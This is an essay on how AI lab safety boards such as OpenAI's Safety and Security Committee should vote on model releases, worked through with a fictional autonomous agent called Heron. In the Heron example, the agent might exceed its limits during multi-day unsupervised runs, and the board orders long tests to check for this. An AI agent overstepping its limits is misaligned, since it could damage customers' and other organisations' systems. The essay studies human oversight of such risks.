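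OpenAI has since at least partly addressed the complaint about a second independent director. Later in September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has advised the US government on testing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It didn't mention staff for the committee.

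If nobody has left, Christiano is the committee's fifth member, which prevents ties when everyone is present. Before he joined, Kolter was both the chair and the only machine learning researcher on the committee, so the others had two reasons to defer to him. Now a second specialist can disagree with Kolter on technical questions, and when they do disagree, a lawyer or a general with a doubt might find it easier to speak up.

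### What carries over from drug panels and ethics boards

By Kolter's account, OpenAI's committee often asks for more data before its final review, so it seems to work more like an IRB than an FDA panel. If it resolves members' objections before voting, as IRBs often do, a long series of 5 to 0 votes wouldn't prove that its members are afraid to disagree.

A board of four or five is about half the size of a typical drug panel. In the cascade model, voting in turn reduces the accuracy of such a small board only slightly. But a lone dissenter still faces three or four colleagues, and in Asch's experiments a majority of that size was enough to produce nearly the full conformity effect. A secret ballot gives the dissenter little cover, because after a 4 to 1 vote each member of the majority has only four people to suspect.

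Members of a lab safety board also deal with the same people for years, whereas many FDA panel members attend as temporary experts and may never see the company's executives again. Releases can also come close together; OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A member who held up one model in September may not want to hold up another in October, even if the second is riskier. Frequent releases make it easy to keep accepting the same risk, because each model differs only slightly from the last one the board approved.

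Financial conflicts of interest are a harder problem. The FDA can exclude a cardiologist who owns too many shares in a drug company, but OpenAI's committee members all help run the organization whose products they review. Even a director who serves only the Foundation has some reason to want the company to do well. The Foundation received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and Not For Private Gain puts the stake's value at close to $200 billion. If a successful launch raised the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would have about $2 billion more for medical research and other good causes.

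A secret ballot can't remove this incentive, because the Foundation gains from the release whoever voted for it. The rule that directors may consider only the mission doesn't entirely solve the problem either, since a director could sincerely believe that $2 billion for medical research serves the mission. The best protection is probably to have some members who don't have to raise or spend the Foundation's money.

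A secret ballot would still help against pressure from executives, who can make a member's position unpleasant or oppose their reappointment. A member may not want to lose a seat on the board of a leading AI company because it brings a lot of prestige and access, whereas a seat on an FDA panel is a minor part of most members' careers.

Launch dates add to the pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. When a company has booked the hall and briefed journalists, a member who asks for another week is asking it to accept public embarrassment, whereas an IRB member who asks for changes usually disappoints just one research team. A board can reduce this pressure by deciding on a model before management announces a date, though management may not want to wait.

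### Five votes on one briefing

Lab safety boards probably differ most from FDA panels in where their evidence comes from. A drug panel hears from the manufacturer, from FDA reviewers who have analyzed the manufacturer's data themselves, and from members of the public. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, company leadership briefs its safety committee on safety tests of major models. The committee also talks regularly to the safety and security teams, which is a safeguard, but those teams work for OpenAI.

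The committee also depends on those teams being large and stable enough to find problems. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, part-time directors without their own staff would struggle to notice if the testing had got worse.

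No voting procedure can correct for a fact that nobody on the board has heard. Suppose five members are each right 80% of the time and four must vote yes to approve a release. If they vote simultaneously, they will approve 0.7% of dangerous models. If they vote in turn, and the last two always vote yes when the first three have, they will approve 1.2%. But if the briefing leaves out the decisive problem for 3% of dangerous models, and everyone votes yes on those, the board will approve at least 3% of dangerous models under either procedure.

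| | Dangerous models approved when voting in turn | When voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| The board relies on the briefing alone | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| An outside tester catches half of the omissions | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Adding the tester helps about three times as much as changing the vote. The exact figures depend on the invented 3%, but a board with time for only one reform should probably improve its evidence.

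In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If these assessors could report directly to the committee, its members would have a second account to compare with management's. Their work would help much less if the committee received only the company's summary.

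Because the evidence is confidential, it is also hard to find out whether these voting procedures work. A lab can't publish a file that explains how to misuse its model, but it could publish the committee's voting rule, how many releases the committee reviewed and how many it delayed. After a few years, it could remove the dangerous details from the voting records and let researchers study them.

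### A procedure for a five-member board

Suppose a company asks its five-member safety board to approve Heron, a fictional AI agent that can work on a customer's software for days without supervision. Management wants to launch Heron in ten days, at an event it has already announced.

The board first agrees to vote on whether Heron, with the proposed safeguards, has less than a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in its first six months. It defines a serious incident as a break-in to another organization's systems or more than $10 million in damage. Without a definition, one member might vote on the risk of a global catastrophe and another on the risk of bad publicity.

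The board also agrees that Heron stays unreleased until four of the five members vote yes, even if the launch date passes. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a no. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a similar default for an earlier stage of development, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs.

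If each member is right 80% of the time, requiring four votes instead of three cuts wrong approvals from 5.8% to 0.7% but raises wrong refusals from 5.8% to 26.3%. When half of the proposed models are dangerous, the stricter rule is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than four times as bad as a wrong refusal. That seems likely for a model like Heron, because after a refusal the company can fix the problem and resubmit the model in a few weeks.

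Two days before the meeting, each member fills in a sealed form with a probability, the strongest reason on each side and any fact the others may have missed. A secretary who doesn't report to management circulates a list of the reasons and facts, without names or probabilities. At the meeting, a member other than the chair leads the discussion, starting with that list. Management answers questions and then leaves the room.

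Everyone then votes at the same time and writes down a new probability. The secretary tells management the decision and any conditions, but withholds the named votes for two years or until every current member has come up for reappointment, whichever is later. Any member who voted no can send a written objection to someone who can postpone the release.

These steps don't all have the same support:

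| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Set the question and the default in advance | Inference from arithmetic and from past FDA votes |
| Write down sealed judgements | Evidence from experiments, mostly with students judging lines |
| Circulate facts without names | Inference. Experiments show that groups overlook facts only one member knows, but haven't tested this remedy |
| Let someone other than the chair lead | Mostly inference. Recordings show that chairs and lead reviewers do much of the talking |
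| Vote at the same time | Evidence that FDA panels became less unanimous, and weak evidence that their advice improved |
| Keep the names from management | Inference. Experiments on open and secret votes have mixed results |
| Escalate dissent | Inference from cases such as the Challenger launch |

The delay before management sees the names is one of the weaker steps, given how the Federal Reserve's members reacted to a five-year delay. Management may also guess how board members voted from the questions they asked. Destroying the names would protect members better, but it would prevent a proper investigation if Heron caused a disaster.

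### How the board votes on Heron

Before the meeting, the board's five members privately estimated the chance of a serious incident. Ana, who chairs the board, and Bruno each put it at 1%, Dalia at 1.5%, Emeka at 3% and Chen at 6%, so three members are below the 2% limit and two are above it. Chen, a security specialist, has noticed that none of the safety tests lasted longer than two hours, although customers will let Heron run for days. Emeka feels uneasy about the model but can't say exactly why.

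Suppose first that the board skips the new procedure and holds a roll call. Management presents the results for forty minutes. Ana praises the team's work and votes yes, followed by Bruno and Dalia. Emeka decides that three colleagues with no doubts have probably understood the file better than he has, and votes yes too. Heron now has the four votes it needs. A no from Chen wouldn't stop the release, and he will have to work with these people on the next model, so he votes yes and suggests longer tests next time.

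The minutes record a vote of 5 to 0 but don't show that Emeka was following what seemed like evidence and Chen was avoiding an argument. The result of the roll call depended partly on where Chen was sitting, because if he had voted first and mentioned the two-hour tests, the others might have stopped to think about them.

Under the new procedure, Chen's point about the tests is on the list that everyone reads before the meeting. Bruno, who leads the discussion, asks management whether anyone has tested Heron for longer than two hours and learns that nobody has.

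| Member | Before the meeting | Roll call | After the discussion | Simultaneous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (chair) | 1% | Yes | 1% | Yes |
| Bruno | 1% | Yes | 1.5% | Yes |
| Dalia | 1.5% | Yes | 2.5% | No |
| Emeka | 3% | Yes | 3% | No |
| Chen | 6% | Yes | 5% | No |

Heron gets two of the four votes it needs. Simultaneous voting alone would have stopped the release, since only three members were below the limit before the meeting. The discussion changed Dalia's vote and gave the board something specific to ask for.

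The probabilities show how worried each member is, which the votes leave out. Before the meeting, most members' probabilities were below the limit, but Chen's was so much higher that the average was 2.5%, above the limit. The board shouldn't decide by the average, because a member who wanted to block Heron could write 50% and outweigh everybody else. It's safer to decide by votes and use the probabilities to see who has a concern worth discussing.

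The board tells management to run 60 three-day tests, and the launch event goes ahead without Heron. Two weeks later, the company reports that Heron stayed within its limits in all 60. If Heron exceeded its limits in 5% of long runs, the chance of no failures in 60 tests would be only 4.6%. This is enough for Dalia and Emeka, and the board approves the release by 4 to 1.

Chen is still opposed. If Heron misbehaved in 1% of long runs, there would be a 55% chance of seeing 60 clean tests anyway. Customers might start a thousand such runs a day, so about ten would fail daily. In a written objection, he names this risk and explains what would change his mind. With 300 clean tests, a 1% failure rate would become unlikely, because it would produce a result that good only 4.9% of the time.

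The objection needs to go to someone who can postpone the release but has no stake in it. Such a person would be hard to find inside OpenAI. If a committee member sent a signed objection to the Foundation's full board, Altman, the chief executive, would learn how that member had voted, because he sits on the board. The two directors known to serve only the Foundation, Kolter and Christiano, already sit on the committee. An outside reviewer or a government office would be more independent, but the company would first have to agree to show them the evidence.

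Suppose Heron's maker has agreed to let an outside reviewer postpone a release by a week. The reviewer reads Chen's objection and asks the company to respond. The company offers to limit customers to two-hour runs until it has finished 300 long tests, and the reviewer lets the release go ahead. If the remaining tests turn up no problems, the board will have delayed a safe product by more than two weeks, and management will probably mention this the next time Chen asks for more data.
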